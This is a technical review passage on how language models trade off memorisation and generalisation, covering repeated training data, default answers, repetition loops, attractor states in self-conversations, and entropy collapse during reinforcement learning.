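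Repeating training data did the most damage at an intermediate number of repetitions. When an 800-million-parameter model was trained 100 times on 0.1% of the data, it predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. A few repetitions did little harm, and neither did very many repetitions of a much smaller subset. The worst results came as models began to predict the repeated text almost perfectly. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that at this point the subset is small enough to memorise but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. They did not measure how much capacity the memorised text used.

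Repeated training data particularly harmed copying, a general mechanism that works on any text. The researchers tested this by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. In the worst case, models trained with 3% repeated data predicted the copies as poorly as models a third of their size. On ordinary new text, the same amount of repetition was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%. Repetition also damaged induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Models use them to continue patterns in the prompt, so this is direct evidence that memorising can weaken a mechanism for handling unfamiliar text.

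Performance also fell slightly more on Python code, which differed from the models' training text, than on ordinary text. This happened mostly when 50% to 90% of the training data was repeated, far more than a developer would normally allow.

When the researchers fine-tuned the models trained on repeated text, the models forgot that text but still did worse than models trained from scratch. This is a reason to doubt that deleting memorised text from a finished model would repair the damage.

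The 2022 experiments used training runs that were short by current standards. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that repeating data even twice could noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but they expected longer training to reduce the effect. The later rote-learning study is compatible with their findings because it repeated only a few hundred short facts, which take up little capacity, and mostly tested whether models could use those facts. Hernandez and colleagues repeated far more text, about 100 million tokens in the run that most harmed the 800-million-parameter model, and tested how well models handled everything else.

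### Small models that extrapolate

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report that spare capacity itself encourages memorising at the expense of generalisation. They trained four models on single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, solved all four in each of ten attempts. The larger ones, with 5,000 to 10.6 million parameters, solved every training problem but failed all 40 attempts at the omitted problems. When trained on 50 capital cities instead, the smallest model learned 8% of them and the others learned them all. After training on arithmetic and capitals together, no model solved the omitted problems.

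The test is very small, with four missing problems and only three different answers (12, 2 and −2). Barron and White also reported each model's best result during training, which favours a model that succeeds only some of the time. On problems with numbers up to 19, the smallest model scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. Its success was limited to numbers within its training range, and Barron and White conclude that it had not learned a general procedure for arithmetic.

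The larger models probably failed because they had only 196 problems to learn from and could memorise them all. They did not grok either, and the largest still failed the missing problems after 1.5 million training steps. Du and colleagues' network, trained on 40,000 sums, both learned to add and memorised exceptions. So the trade-off that Barron and White found between facts and rules does not hold for small networks in general, and may depend on the small amount of data they used.

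### Larger models and rare tasks

With a wide mixture of data, larger models can be better at learning general rules. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a study involving the AI research company Goodfire and several universities, start from a standard formula for how loss falls with scale:

loss = irreducible loss + A ÷ (parameters)^0.46 + B ÷ (training tokens)^0.51

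More data shrinks only the last term of the formula. Even with unlimited data, the term for size would be about 2.9 times as large in a model with a tenth of the parameters. If the formula still holds with unlimited data, which the researchers do not assume, a small model can never learn some of what a larger one learns.

To find out what the small model misses, they analysed a simple network that learns several tasks with a limited number of shared features. The network does best to keep the features with the highest utility:

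utility of a feature = frequency of its task × importance of the feature within the task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and in each task the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's main feature is next at 0.05. A network therefore needs room for five features before it begins to learn the rare task.

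A small network can start to learn a rare task each time it appears, but training on common tasks then overwrites the changes. A larger network already has the features it needs for the common tasks, so training on them changes it little, and what it learns about the rare task can build up. The premise that well-predicted examples stop changing the parameters therefore supports both the view that memorising harms generalisation and the view that it helps. Once the network predicts an example well, it may not learn the rule behind it, but training on that example also stops overwriting what the network is learning about other things.

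Huang and colleagues then tested this account on OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary training text. In one, 100 arbitrary tokens had a hidden order, and the model had to say how two of them compared. In the other, the tokens stood for numbers in modular addition. The researchers withheld half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing, so a model could not pass by memorising the training pairs.

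Larger models learned the tasks even when they appeared less often in the training data than smaller models needed, and they answered withheld pairs correctly. Grokking on modular addition appeared only in the larger models, and only when the task was frequent. Models learned the comparison task less well when its examples arrived in groups separated by many batches of ordinary text, even though the total number of examples was the same. Training on ordinary text randomly interfered with a group of neurons involved in this task in the 20-million-parameter model, but hardly at all in the 1-billion-parameter one.

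Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation can support generalisation, because a model that retains examples for longer can combine what it learns from them. The spacing experiment is consistent with this, but their measurements mostly track how well a model retains features of the task rather than information about particular examples. Model size also affects much besides retention. The withheld pairs came from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the study shows that larger models learn more rules but doesn't test whether those rules still work when the task changes. The researchers also suggest that developers could sometimes teach a rare task more cheaply by including more examples of it than by enlarging the model.

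### Where the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed and in how far the test cases were from the training data.

| Experiment | Model size | What researchers varied | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals of rare pictures | Small image networks | Memorisation, through weight decay | New combinations of familiar parts | Memorising helped |
| Invented facts | 1 to 14 billion parameters | Memorisation, through repetition | New wording and languages | Memorising helped |
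| Knights and knaves | 8 billion; GPT-4o-mini's size is not public | Amount of training; memorisation only observed | New puzzles, other sizes, reversed roles | Both rose together, but models failed with reversed roles |
| Grokking | Small networks | Amount of training; memorisation only observed | Other entries in the same table | The rule came after memorising |
| Repeated text | Up to about 1 billion | Memorisation, through repetition | New text, copying, Python code | Memorising harmed, most at intermediate repetition |
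| Single-digit arithmetic | 1,500 to 10.6 million | Model size; memorisation only observed | Missing problems, then larger numbers | Only the smallest solved missing problems; it failed on larger numbers |
| Inserted rare tasks | 4 million to 4 billion | Model size, task frequency and spacing | Withheld pairs of the same kind | Larger models learned rarer rules |

Several findings that seem to conflict are compatible because they hold under different conditions. Repeating content makes it easier for a model to use, but enough repeated content can strain the model's capacity and make it worse at other things. A small model may find a pattern in a tiny dataset that a larger one would memorise, but it lacks the capacity to learn the rarer rules in a broad mixture of data. Memorised parts help with new combinations as long as the parts keep their meaning, which they don't when a puzzle reverses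 the roles of knights and knaves.

Disagreement remains about altered questions, where the memorised answer is wrong. Feldman's theorem does not cover them, and none of these experiments varied how thoroughly a model had memorised a question before the question was altered to have a different answer. The experiment with reversed knights and knaves comes closest, but all its training puzzles used the ordinary meaning of "knight". A model could have failed the reversed version because it had learned that meaning well, even if it did not remember any of the puzzles.

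## Default answers, loops and attractor states

An altered riddle closely resembles a question that a model may have stored, but other unfamiliar inputs have no close match, or are so open-ended that almost any reply would do. The model then often falls back on a safe guess, a repeated phrase or a habitual subject. According to Premise 4, loops and other stuck patterns are signs of the same fault that makes models recite familiar answers. That is right only if the material models fall back on is memorised.

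### The best guess without looking

Researchers used to assume that neural networks behave erratically, and with misplaced confidence, on inputs unlike their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern. As inputs became stranger, the networks' predictions drifted towards a single default answer, close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input:

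default answer = the one prediction that gives the lowest average loss over all the training examples

Suppose 50% of a network's training photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 20% birds. If the network had to give the same probabilities for every photograph, it would do best with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its prediction for a badly blurred photograph should move towards those numbers. The best default answer also depends on the scoring. In one task, networks estimated the reward for each possible label and for declining to answer. A right label earned +1, a wrong one −4 and declining 0. A blind guess among ten equally common labels would earn 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best default is to decline.

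Kang and colleagues saw this drift on eight datasets, mostly of images. They traced it to the network's later layers, where the activity that carried information about the input shrank when the input was unfamiliar. The output then depended mainly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network.

This kind of default is not memorisation of particular examples, because removing one photograph of a cat from the training data would hardly change the proportion of cats.

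In language models, the default answer can come from a much narrower set of examples. For *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, some of which required knowledge it lacked. In one run, the correct answers to these unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to the familiar ones were spread evenly from A to D. The less the model knew about the subject of a new question, the closer its predictions were to half B and half C.

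The researchers also changed the default answer to "I don't know". When they gave this label to the unfamiliar training questions, the model gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of these labels to training questions regardless of familiarity, how often the model gave the reply no longer depended on how familiar a new question was.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. With a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, a random guess among four letters scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed when declining to answer also scored −3, and declined when doing so scored 0.

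This work suggests an explanation for the case Karpathy described, in which a marking model gave perfect marks to solutions that trailed off into gibberish. Kang, Wallace and colleagues also trained models to judge whether answers were correct. The marks these models gave to new unfamiliar answers drifted towards the maximum when all the unfamiliar answers in the training data were correct, and towards zero when all of them were wrong. The explanation is tentative because the questions in this experiment were unfamiliar only in subject matter, whereas gibberish is unfamiliar in form.

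### Falling back on common words

Those experiments used small networks and a model from 2023, but newer models also have defaults. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied four families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 405 billion parameters. In every family they found a single direction in the model's output layer that encodes how common each token is in ordinary text. They could then split each prediction into two parts:

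probability of a token ∝ (frequency of the token in ordinary text)^λ × (support from the context)

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. Suppose one candidate token is 100 times as common as another and the context supports both equally. With λ = 1, the common token is 100 times as likely, with λ = 0.5 it is 10 times as likely, and with λ = 0 the two are equally likely.

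Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the model read more. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ jumped at the join and then fell again. Reliance on frequency therefore depends on how much useful information the context contains, not on its length.

This default can get in the way of a better answer. Liu and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama scored higher on school mathematics problems when they reduced λ and lower when they raised it. The result resembles premise 3, since something learned in training interfered with a computation that could have done better. But a model that memorised no passages would still learn how often words occur across the training set. Larger models also tended to rely less on word frequency.

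A model can also have a default when the input is clear but allows several right answers. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports tests in which models attempted such logic puzzles 32 times each. On one set of puzzles with six solutions, the most frequent solution made up 58% to 72% of valid answers. If models had chosen evenly, it would have made up 26%, which is more than a sixth because some solution always comes out ahead by chance. Different models often had the same default. The researchers then renamed the values so that the solution that had come first in name order came as late as possible. Pairs of models moved to the same new default on 64% to 75% of problems, compared with 22% to 27% by chance. A stored answer would be unlikely to move in this way, so the order in which models search for solutions is a better explanation.

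### Repetition and invention

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of facts. In a typical prompt, they had the model complete a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They distinguished three fallbacks, in order of increasing complexity: repeating an earlier item, producing degenerate text (the same pattern with small variations), and inventing a plausible but false item.

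Weaker models mostly repeated themselves, while stronger models more often invented facts. When the researchers asked Pythia models about people who did not exist, about 15% of the answers from models with fewer than a billion parameters were inventions, compared with over 30% from larger models. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia mainly repeated facts after its first 2 to 4 billion training tokens, then gave more correct answers and more inventions as training continued. Instruction tuning generally shifted models the same way. Within a single long answer, models moved in the opposite direction, giving correct items first, then inventions, and finally repeating themselves.

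These findings fit poorly with premise 4, because models with more parameters can store more, yet they repeated themselves less. Ivgi and colleagues also looked for a fourth fallback, reciting training text word for word, but found no sign of it when the models in their tests ran out of facts. They note that Nasr and colleagues saw such recitation in 2023 with other off-distribution inputs.

Later models still loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that reasoning models can get stuck repeating the same text in their reasoning, especially at low temperatures. Smaller models in a family looped more than larger ones, and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning looped far more than the model they imitated. Harder competition problems also caused more looping in most models, which fits the idea that repetition is a response to difficulty. Raising the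 temperature helps with loops, but in earlier experiments by Ivgi and colleagues, random sampling reduced repetition and increased made-up content, which is harder for a user to spot.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, prompted 16 models with 36 neutral openings, such as "Actually," and left out the chat template, which normally marks text as a conversation with a user. They counted a text as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repetition took up at least 5% of the output. By this definition, 1.9% of texts from DeepSeek models and 10.3% of those from Qwen models were degenerate. In more than 96% of the degenerate texts, the repetition continued until the text reached its length limit.

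Some of the repeated text was probably memorised. Llama models repeated working web addresses of personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. A model could produce a working address by chance if it was made from a common name, but these more likely came from the training data. Qwen's loops often consisted of conversational phrases such as "let me know", so a loop does not have to contain memorised text.

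### What makes a pattern an attractor

The term "attractor" comes from the mathematics of systems that change step by step. The state is everything that determines what happens next, and the update rule, F, gives the next state:

next state = F(current state)

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so F(x) = x. A cycle is a set of states that the system visits repeatedly in the same order. The basin of a fixed point or cycle is the set of all states from which the system ends up there. A fixed point or cycle is an attractor if its basin includes all the states close to it, so that the system returns after a small disturbance.

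Suppose two copies of a chatbot exchange messages. Each copy sees only the last message and always gives the same reply to it. The state is then the last message, and the rule might include:

F("Take care!") = "Bye for now!"

F("Bye for now!") = "Take care!"

Once "Take care!" or "Bye for now!" appears, the copies alternate between the two messages forever, in a cycle of length two. To test whether the cycle is an attractor, a researcher could change one "Take care!" to "Take great care!". If the reply is still "Bye for now!", the conversation has returned to the cycle. If the reply is "Why, is something wrong?" and a new conversation starts, the cycle does not attract even nearby messages. The researcher could not distinguish these cases by watching the undisturbed loop, however long it ran.

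Real conversations fit this definition less neatly. A model normally sees the whole conversation, which grows with every message, so the full state never repeats. Researchers therefore track part of the state, such as the wording of the last message. Sampling also makes the next state random. If a loop has a 99% chance of continuing at each message, it lasts 100 messages on average and has a 74% chance of still running after 30. Researchers can hardly distinguish such a loop from a permanent one in a thirty-turn experiment. For reasons like these, Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026) argue in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* that attractors are generally not well defined for language models.

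Cycles are unavoidable in text that never stops if the program always takes the most likely token and the model sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. The number of possible states is enormous but finite, so the text must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat everything that followed it. The important questions are how soon this happens and from how many starting points.

Researchers also use "attractor" more loosely. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes model-specific attractors in what 20 models made when given a computer and complete freedom. Pictures of the Mandelbrot set, the Game of Life and NASA missions were among the most common subjects. These choices recurred across separate sessions, but researchers would have to disturb a session in progress to tell whether a model would return to its subject.

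### Memories as attractors

In one kind of network, the stored memories are attractors in the strict sense. The physicist John Hopfield described it in 1982 as a model of associative memory, which recalls a whole pattern from a damaged or partial version. Each unit in the network has the value +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the designer sets the weight between every two units:

weight between units i and j = (value of i in the pattern) × (value of j in the pattern)

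Each unit then repeatedly multiplies the other units' values by the weights, adds up the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. Suppose the stored pattern is + + − + − and the first unit flips, giving − + − + −. The first unit's total is (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) + (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 4, which is positive, so the unit flips back. The totals for the other four units have the right signs too, so the network recovers the stored pattern in one round.

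A designer can store several patterns by adding their weights together and delete one by subtracting its weights. Premise 4 would be close to true for such a network, because removing a memory generally removes an attractor. But some attractors are patterns that nobody stored. The example with every sign flipped, − − + − +, is as stable as the original, and a network that stores several patterns can also settle into blends of them.

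Like an associative memory, a language model can complete a memorised passage from its opening. But an associative memory stays at the pattern it has recalled, whereas a language model goes on to other text after the passage ends. An associative memory would also correct small errors in the opening, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that altering the opening sharply reduced models' recall of memorised passages.

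The calculation in an attention head has the same form as one update of a modern version of Hopfield's network, but the patterns it retrieves come from the current text, not the training data. This is consistent with the fact that most loops repeat something the model has just written. To establish that a language model's attractors are stored training passages, researchers would have to show that generation reaches the same passages from many starting points, returns to them after a disturbance, and does neither when the passages are absent from the training data.

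### Paraphrases that alternate between two forms

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing return after disturbance. They asked a model to paraphrase a sentence, then to paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The model saw only the latest version each time, so the text itself was the state. Instead of wandering through the many ways of saying the same thing, models tended to alternate between two forms. The researchers measured this with a score:

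two-step similarity = 1 − average edit distance between each paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier

Edit distance runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o mini. For comparison, a direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68, or a similarity of 0.32.

Wang and colleagues then edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. The alternation also continued when they switched at random between four prompts or alternated between four models. Higher temperatures increased the differences between versions, but the cycle continued until the text became nonsense.

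This is good evidence that something pulls the text back towards its earlier forms. The experiment comes close to the strict test, which would be to disturb the text once and check whether it returned to the same two paraphrases. The researchers had the model write ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one. When they chose a candidate at random instead, the alternation weakened, so their selection method accounts for part of the effect.

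Memorised passages probably don't cause the cycle. Each sentence led to its own pair of paraphrases rather than to a common stock of stored texts, and the cycle continued when the models took turns paraphrasing. According to Wang and colleagues, the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. The previous wording is always a valid paraphrase of the new one, and models increasingly produce wordings that are easy for them to predict.

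A cycle is not always a fault. Repeated translation between two languages gave a similarity of 0.87 between texts two steps apart. A good translator who translated a paragraph and then translated it back would also produce something close to the original.

### Models that talk to copies of themselves

The most striking examples come from conversations between copies of one model. Anthropic described the best-known case in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a developer's report on a model's behaviour and safety), and Ko and Geiping (2026) summarise it in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. In more than 90% of self-conversations, the two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, using a much smaller vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

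A possible explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the tone of the message it receives. If every reply were 10% warmer than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as warm as the opening. A small bias and feedback would be enough to produce this, without a stored passage about bliss. The fact that many conversations end in the same place does not show what would happen after a disturbance.

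In an informal experiment in February 2026, a wider range of models each talked to a copy of themselves for 30 turns. Each conversation began with one of five open-ended prompts, such as an invitation to discuss anything at all, and a given model ended up in roughly the same state whichever prompt was used. Copies of GPT-5.2 usually began designing procedures and frameworks, while copies of Grok drifted into strings of disconnected technical and mystical words. Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

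Changes to the instructions had mixed effects. A prompt that forbade GPT-5.2 to design systems delayed the habit, but by turn 22 the copies were building a branching decision procedure. A request to start by discussing climbing ended in a two-line loop, with both copies repeating remarks about how grades vary between gyms. When the prompt included both instructions, the conversation stayed on climbing in all three runs. These variations changed the starting point or the instructions, but none disturbed a settled conversation and then let it continue, so they also do not test whether a conversation would return to its settled pattern.

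Ko and Geiping ran a more systematic study in which models debated 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. They report seven models in the abstract but list ten in the methods section. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic so that differences between topics would not obscure differences between models. Conversations between copies of the same model began close together and gradually separated into regions characteristic of each model.

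One of their measures is weaker than it looks. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own final messages. They read a score above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight scores they list are above 1. But so is the score for any two groups of points, because:

average squared distance between two groups = spread of the first + spread of the second + squared distance between their centres

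Spread here means a group's average squared distance from its own centre. Two equally spread groups that overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight scores are below 2.

The repeated runs are better evidence, because when Ko and Geiping ran selected debates three times with different random seeds, the conversations ended in comparable regions. Different models' conversations also separated from one another when both copies had the neutral role of discussant, so the debate format was not the cause. Another model's ratings of the messages showed recognisable differences in style. For example, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself much more than the others.

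When different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than in their conversations with copies of themselves. The influence was often unequal. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would with a copy of itself and 1 means it ends where its partner would, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

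Because a partner from another model family influences the conversation throughout, these debates measure how far a model moves from its usual pattern, but not whether it returns to that pattern once the influence stops. Researchers could test this by bringing in the other model for a few turns and then replacing it with a copy of the first.

The study also gives evidence that exaggeration does not fully explain attractor states. In the neutral discussions, each model settled at its own level of support for the proposition. Models did not push their initial opinions to extremes, which should have happened if every reply exaggerated the last.

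### Loops inside the network

Du and Tanaka-Ishii looked for signs of looping in the model's predictions as well as its words. They treated the model's probabilities for the next token as its state, and measured how freely this state moved as the text grew. Their measure, the correlation dimension, is the number d in:

share of pairs of states closer together than distance ε ∝ ε^d

If the states lie along a line, halving ε halves the share of close pairs, so d is 1. If they are spread over a surface, halving ε cuts the share to a quarter, so d is 2. The dimension d stayed steady during ordinary writing but fell sharply as a model began to loop, which means the model's predictions had become confined to a small region.

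To explain how this could happen, the researchers built a simple system in which a point moves left or right at random and its average position so far influences the next move. At high temperatures, the point wanders over the whole space. Below a critical temperature, an early lean to the left makes further moves to the left more likely, and the point gets trapped on that side. Weakening the influence of the past by only 0.01% at each step freed it.

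Du and Tanaka-Ishii applied the same idea to language models. During generation, they identified the few directions that persisted most strongly in the model's working memory of the current text, and damped them. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of texts that avoided collapse (looping and loss of variety within a single text) from 8% to 56%. When they instead adjusted the temperature continuously to hold the next-token entropy at 1 nat, damping raised the share from 5% to 33%.

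The second experiment also shows that falling entropy is not the whole cause of loops, since most texts still collapsed when the entropy could not fall. (Loss of variety across separate samples is a different matter.)

The damping result is evidence against premise 4. Damping changed the model's working memory of the current text but not its parameters, so the model avoided many loops without losing anything it had memorised. Memorised content could still have influenced which directions persisted, and many texts collapsed despite the damping. But a developer could reduce loops without first deleting knowledge. The experiment tested a change to the update rule, so it does not show whether a looping model would return to its loop after a disturbance.

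### Do models return to base-model behaviour?

One hypothesis about attractor states is that a long, strange conversation takes a model outside the situations its assistant training covered. The effects of that training then wear off, and the model behaves like its base model. If so, attractor states would come mainly from pre-training, where most memorisation happens.

Some evidence supports the first part of the hypothesis. Ko and Geiping cite research by Lu and colleagues, who identified an internal direction along which models drift away from the assistant character in long conversations, particularly when the models discuss themselves. Base models do loop, and Du and Tanaka-Ishii's main example is one that repeated a sentence about the "aestheticization" of art. But drifting away from the assistant character does not necessarily mean returning to the base model, and many other kinds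 of models also loop.

Results from OLMo checkpoints saved during assistant training are evidence against the idea that models simply return to patterns learned in pre-training. In the February 2026 experiment, copies of the model from the supervised fine-tuning stage often ended up sending each other identical offers of help. At one checkpoint, all five conversations ended in exact two-message loops. After the next stage, in which the model learned from preferences between pairs of replies, the copies wrote programming tutorials and stories with advancing plots. Late in reinforcement learning, most conversations dwindled to short, meditative phrases. All these checkpoints shared the same pre-training, so assistant training must have influenced where the conversations ended. Offers of help are also typical of an assistant, not of ordinary web text. With only five conversations per checkpoint,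 the differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be due to chance, but the contrast between stages is large.

GPT-5.2 and Grok have different attractor states, but they also have different base models, so each could be returning to the behaviour of its base model. The OLMo comparison is more useful because it keeps pre-training fixed.

Kwon and Zou's experiment gives another reason to doubt that loss of the assistant setting is enough to cause loops. Leaving out the chat template is a direct way to take a model outside its assistant training. Models tended to ask the user what they wanted when the template was present, but without it most of them wrote coherent text on a wide range of subjects, and even the Qwen models looped in only about a tenth of cases. The subjects varied by model family, with GPT-OSS devoting more than half its output to programming and mathematics, and Llama writing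 more literature than anything else. A conversation between copies adds feedback, which these single texts lacked.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares an assistant model with its base model. The researchers supplied the beginning of a reply on a particular topic, either after a prompt that asked for that topic or after a general prompt that left the choice open. The assistant model's entropy was higher after the general prompt, apparently because the supplied opening conflicted with the topic it would have chosen. The base model's entropy was higher after the prompt that asked for the topic. An assistant model therefore does not simply react to an unexpected context as its base model would. The rise in entropy could still mean that the assistant model was behaving slightly more like the base model, but the base model's choice of topics is more varied, so such a shift would make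 loops less likely.

A better test would follow a self-conversation turn by turn and compare the probabilities that the assistant model and its base model assign to each new message. If the hypothesis is right, the two sets of probabilities should converge as the conversation settles. Even then, memorisation would be only one possible explanation, because a base model has also learned grammar, word frequencies and how to continue a pattern in the preceding text. Continuing a pattern is enough to keep a two-line loop going.

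## Entropy collapse and the loss of variety

A chatbot can repeat itself without getting stuck in a loop. Karpathy said that ChatGPT has only about three jokes. Each may be fluent and complete, so only someone who asks many times will notice the repetition. Premise 4 is that this loss of variety comes from relying too much on memory. Karpathy was unsure of the link, and research on how models lose variety mostly supports his doubt.

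### How researchers measure variety

Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of choices, which is about 3.4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports both entropy and the effective number of choices. Researchers who use natural logarithms measure entropy in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

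A model's output can be varied even when its average entropy per token is low. If a model has memorised 16 jokes of 40 tokens, each with a different first word, and picks one at random, its entropy is 4 bits at the first token and zero at the other 39, an average of 0.1 bits per token. A model that always tells the same joke but words it differently each time could have a higher average.

Researchers use similar names for four different problems:

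| Term | What happens |
|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | A model's next-token entropy falls towards zero during training, especially reinforcement learning |
| Mode collapse | A few answers or phrasings dominate when a model answers many times |
| Model collapse | Models lose rare content when developers train them on text that earlier models generated |
| Attention entropy collapse | Attention heads put nearly all their weight on a few tokens, and training becomes unstable |

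Premise 4 concerns only entropy collapse and mode collapse. Even specialists can confuse mode collapse with model collapse. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, write that researchers commonly consider mode collapse catastrophic, but the two papers they cite for this are about model collapse.

### Why reinforcement learning lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. A model attempted each problem eight times, and a program marked each attempt right or wrong. GRPO, one of the training methods they used, turns each mark into an advantage, which says how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

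advantage = (mark − average mark in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the marks

If six of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the tokens in attempts with positive advantages more likely and the tokens in attempts with negative advantages less likely.

In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and then crept towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. Cui and colleagues found that one simple curve fitted the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

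R = −a × e^H + b

The numbers a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy is 16% at an entropy of 1 nat, 37% at 0.5 nats and 50% at zero. By this formula, the model in this example can never exceed 50%, because entropy cannot fall below zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

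A good fit does not show that falling entropy causes the gains or the plateau. Two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often form a smooth curve when plotted against each other, whatever causes the changes. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers, using different models or data, saw different patterns.

Their explanation for the fall is more informative than the curve. In its simplest form, it is:

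change in entropy ≈ −(step size) × covariance of a token's log probability and its advantage

The covariance is positive when the tokens a model already favours tend to have higher advantages. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. If only A leads to the right answer, the average mark is 0.8, so A's advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) is 0.2 and B's is −0.8. An update with a step size of 1 raises A's probability to 0.92 and cuts the entropy to 0.42 bits. If only B leads to the right answer, an update with the same step size lowers A's probability to 0.60 and raises the entropy to 0.97 bits.

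If B keeps earning the reward, it becomes the likelier token, and the entropy then stops rising and falls with each further update. Rewards that always favour the same answer therefore lead to low entropy, whichever answer the model preferred at first.

Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. It was larger on easier problems, where the model's most probable answers were more often right. Training mostly raised the probability of answers the model was already likely to give.

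The process also reinforces itself because, as *ENVS* points out, each update uses attempts drawn from a model that earlier updates have already narrowed. Eventually all eight attempts at a problem may earn the same mark. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) describes a GRPO run that had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps. The model then followed only a few paths, and its progress stalled.

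### Attempts to keep entropy up

Cui and colleagues tried to prevent entropy collapse by rewarding entropy directly. Small bonuses had little effect, and a large one made entropy explode. One intermediate setting kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with their other baselines. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also kept entropy stable, but it made accuracy worse.

One reason may be that most tokens should be predictable. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is highest at words such as "first", "because" and "however", which steer the reasoning, and that models tend to check and correct themselves where entropy is high. An entropy bonus applied to every token also rewards uncertainty in the middle of a word or a multiplication, where it is useless.

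Cui and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the collapse. At the first step of training, the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. They devised two methods to limit the effect of these tokens. Clip-Cov excludes a random selection of high-covariance tokens, about one in 5,000 of all tokens, from each update. KL-Cov keeps all the tokens but penalises changes to the probabilities of those with the highest covariance. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

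| Training method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit on changes | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Once entropy had levelled off with GRPO, it was more than ten times as high with KL-Cov. The 32-billion-parameter model gained most on the hardest tests. Its score rose from 16.2% to 30.8% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school competition, but only from 84.2% to 84.6% on an easier set.

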